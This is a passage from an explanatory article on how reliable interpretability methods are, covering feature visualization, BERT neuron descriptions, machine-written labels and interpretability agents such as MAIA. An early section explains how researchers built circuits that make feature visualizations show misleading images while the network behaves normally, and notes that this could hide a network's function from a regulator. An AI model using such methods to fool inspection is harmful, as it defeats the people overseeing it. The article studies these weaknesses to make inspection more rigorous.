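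B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number, say 1,000. For a photograph of a feather, D might be 2 and F might be 15. Since E is 1, B is 0 and C is 15, so A behaves exactly like the feather neuron. During feature visualization, E is 0. Now C is 0 and B equals D, so the optimizer produces a doughnut. The classifier's job is easy because the optimizer starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. It was right 99.49 percent of the time. With a small change to the circuit, the team made the neurons display the Mona Lisa.

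A second method needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the team added a component that stays at zero until the activation passes the highest level seen in photographs. Only the optimizer reaches that level, and the added component then determines the picture. In another network, ResNet-50, the team made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

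A company could in principle use these circuits to hide what its network does from anyone who relies on feature visualizations to inspect it, such as a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues consider this scenario rarely plausible and present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept.

### Does ordinary training mislead too?

The obvious reply is that ordinary training has no reason to build such circuits, because nothing in it rewards a network for fooling an optimizer. If that settles the matter, a visualization in an unaltered network should activate much the same neurons as the photographs it is supposed to explain. The team tested this on the output classes of InceptionV1 with the score

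(v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the correlation between the activations from a class's visualization and those from its photographs, s is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and d is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If s is 0.5, d is 0.3 and v is 0.32, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualization like a real example of the class, and 0 means that it might as well be a picture of something else. As mentioned earlier, the similarity was very low until the last third of the layers, which means scores near 0.

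So an ordinary network also processes visualizations and photographs differently, even though no one designed it to. This doesn't prove that the visualizations are wrong, because a picture of cats' faces in strange colours, with no sofa or grass behind them, could activate quite different early neurons and still correctly show what the "cat" output responds to.

The experiments with people are a better test of the reply, because they measure whether the pictures help anyone predict a neuron's behaviour. In ordinary networks, participants reached 82 percent accuracy with visualizations, which would be impossible if the pictures had nothing to do with the neurons. In this respect, ordinary networks do differ from those built to deceive. However, in these same ordinary networks, the pictures became almost useless when the photographs were slightly less extreme. The reply therefore supports using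 feature visualization as a source of ideas about a neuron's strongest responses, but not as a guide to its usual ones. It also doesn't help a regulator, who can't assume that the training was ordinary.

The theorems don't involve deception either. Besides the result about predicting activations, the team proved that visualizations can't guarantee a correct answer to an easier question, whether a new image's activation is closer to the neuron's maximum or its minimum. This remains true even if we know that the neuron's response is a simple weighted sum. Suppose a neuron reads two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and computes

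f = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

If a neuron weights two pixels by 0.9 and 0.1, its activation is highest (1) when both are white and lowest (0) when both are black. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same two pictures, but if only the first pixel is white, the activation is 0.9 with the first pair of weights and 0.1 with the second. This ambiguity disappears with a single pixel, because the two ends of a straight line determine everything in between. A limit on how much the neuron's response can change between similar images also helps, but only if the limit is tight.

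Real neurons are evidently easier to interpret than these examples, but the theorems show that a better optimizer alone could not make visualizations reliable, because even a function's exact maxima and minima don't determine its other values.

### Why BERT's top sentences looked meaningful

The Tübingen experiments took both their test and reference photographs from ImageNet, so they couldn't detect a description that fits one dataset but fails on another. BERT's neuron 221 had this problem, since its apparent meaning changed with the text collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar changes in other neurons. They studied 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences, and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across their four collections.

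They trace the illusion to three sources. One is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each, and the patterns change. Another is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, which explains why patterns appear at all. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include close neighbours, which tend to share a topic. The resulting pattern is real within that neighbourhood but needn't continue along the direction.

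The team checked this by comparing distances between sentences. The top sentences were more often about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours when annotators had found the neuron or direction meaningful than when it had seemed meaningless. The most isolated 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of the top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team removed these outliers.

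The annotators are a third source of variation. The six recorded between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set of sentences. When two annotators looked at the same random sentences, they disagreed about whether there was a pattern 38 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for neurons.

Some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. The team divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. By chance, this would happen 2/5! of the time, or 1.7 percent. In any one collection, it happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, though by chance a pair would almost never do this. So most of what a neuron seems to mean in one collection is specific to that collection. The remedy requires only repeating the analysis on other data.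 The full study covered just the last layer of one model.

### Hypotheses that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the appeal of pictures is dangerous because a striking image gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They advise researchers to become more sceptical as that feeling grows.

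They borrow an example from Huszár of a neuron that detects random noise. Suppose its activation is

a(x) = c − |x|²/2

where c is a constant and x lists how far each pixel is from mid-grey, in standard deviations of the noise. The optimizer will produce a plain grey square, because |x| is then 0. But for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, |x|² is typically about 10,000, so real noise is about 100 units away from the grey square and looks nothing like it. The picture correctly shows the neuron's maximum and gives a completely wrong idea of what the neuron detects.

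They show how to improve a claim in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" can't be falsified, because nobody can say what evidence would count against it. The prediction that such neurons exist could be falsified, but finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better prediction is that removing them will lower accuracy. The strongest version is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis: if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

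They had reasons to doubt that easily described neurons matter most. In one language model, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" hardly affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. In their own work, networks trained to avoid neurons that favour particular classes performed as well as before and sometimes better. This last result has limited bearing on curve detectors, because a neuron that responds only to curves can still be active for clocks, cups and wheels.

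According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), causal and mechanistic studies now more often state hypotheses that could fail, though most are only weakly or moderately falsifiable. The paper calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

### Descriptions written by machines

Testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 neurons that the 2023 study counted in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Language models have far more units, so researchers have tried to automate the inspection. An early system, MILAN (2022), was trained on human annotations to describe a neuron from the images that activate it most. Its developers at MIT now regard such one-step descriptions mainly as hypotheses. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* notes that these descriptions cover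 a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise.

Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability* summarizes a 2023 study in which Bills and colleagues had one language model describe the neurons of another. Larger models wrote slightly better descriptions, but the model that predicted activations from those descriptions still fell short of human performance. Scores also dropped steeply for neurons from larger networks.

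Newer models have the same problem as BERT's annotators. Their descriptions fit a feature's top examples well but don't reliably describe how the feature behaves on other inputs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on other languages, alphabets and wordings. In a manual check of features that had missed a sentence, 92 percent of the Sonnet labels described the feature's top examples at least partly.

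Some common ways to score descriptions would not reveal this. In one test from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model is shown what activates a feature and picks the correct description out of ten. In another, it gets a description and ten excerpts, and picks the five that activated the feature. These tests measure whether a description distinguishes one feature from others. However, all ten excerpts strongly activated some feature, so a good score doesn't show that the description works for weak or moderate responses.

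*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses another method, in which a language model rates how closely a new description matches the one on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. Neuronpedia's default labels also come from a language model, so a description can get the top score for repeating that model's mistake.

People could catch some of these errors, but the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) finds that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related fields. Researchers who do use human evaluators most often show them a feature's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits. The BERT study showed that a description can pass this test and still be wrong.

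### Agents that design their own test images

A person who suspects that a neuron detects bow ties can test this with pictures of a bow tie on a dog, on a child and on a plain background. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that works this way. It uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short programs that run experiments. MAIA usually starts with the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most. It can then generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing ones (for example, by adding antelope horns to a horse) and measure how the activation changes. To limit confirmation bias, it can get descriptions of the images from a new instance of GPT-4V without access to the earlier experiments.

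The team compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three networks, and with human experts, who had the same tools as MAIA, on a quarter of them. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, which made 42 prompts per neuron across the three methods. A second copy of the model used each description to choose, from all 42, the seven prompts most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron. An image generator turned the chosen prompts into pictures, and the team measured the neuron's activations. Pooling the prompts penalizes incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, the seven prompts chosen as least likely may include dogs, which will activate the neuron.

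MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. This is an improvement on labelling top images, but the test is closer to Borowski's easy task than to the harder version from 2023, because a description has to separate strong activation from a neutral baseline, for instance Venetian masks from red buses. The prompts also won't reveal a trigger that all three methods miss.

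Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance because it could favour evidence for its first idea and draw conclusions from too few images, mistakes that people also make. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, agents of this type did better than earlier methods on FIND, a benchmark of functions with known correct descriptions, but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

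Other work has used the same approach with different models. SAIA, the system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), gives a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more freedom in how it writes and displays its experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### When the human answers are doubtful

The most thorough comparison with published human explanations concerns attention heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that researchers had already explained. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Given the components of each circuit, the agent had to work out what each one did, using attention patterns, activation patching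 and a tool that converts intermediate activations into word predictions. It ran about 14 experiments per component. GPT-5 then judged which published explanations each of the agent's descriptions matched.

The agent did fairly well but didn't consistently reproduce the published explanations. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step scored about as well, so being able to design its own experiments didn't consistently raise the agent's scores. The agent did, however, test its ideas on new kinds of sentences.

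Some of the disagreements were probably due to human error. Researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues therefore checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label may have described the original examples well, but it looks wrong as a general description.

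The agent's successes are also hard to interpret. When the team asked Claude about the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences without showing it any data, it could list specific heads and their roles from memory. The team then mixed real experimental results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy held up at first as noise increased, but dropped clearly once α exceeded 0.7. The noise wouldn't have mattered if Claude had relied only on memory, so it did use the evidence. The stable scores at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

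To avoid depending on human answers, the team tried swapping the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's predictions should hardly change. They measured the distance between two heads as

½ (√J_QK + √J_OV)

where J_QK is the change in the model's predictions after swapping the weights that determine where the heads read, and J_OV is the change after swapping those that determine what they write. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.5, the score is 0.6. These are the averages for the five tasks they tested:

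| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average in every task, though only barely for coloured objects. The agent's best runs scored higher than the experts in three of the five tasks. Its results varied so much between runs that a single answer is unreliable, but a researcher can use this score to choose among several runs without knowing the published answer. The experts' scores are also low, at most 0.21 out of 1, so their groups fit the swapping data only loosely.

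Claude Opus 4.1 came out in 2025, and newer models may well do better on the same six circuits. They were probably also trained on more text about these circuits, which would make a high score even harder to interpret. Circuits that nobody has described yet would be a fairer test, but there would be no human explanation to compare the model's answers with.
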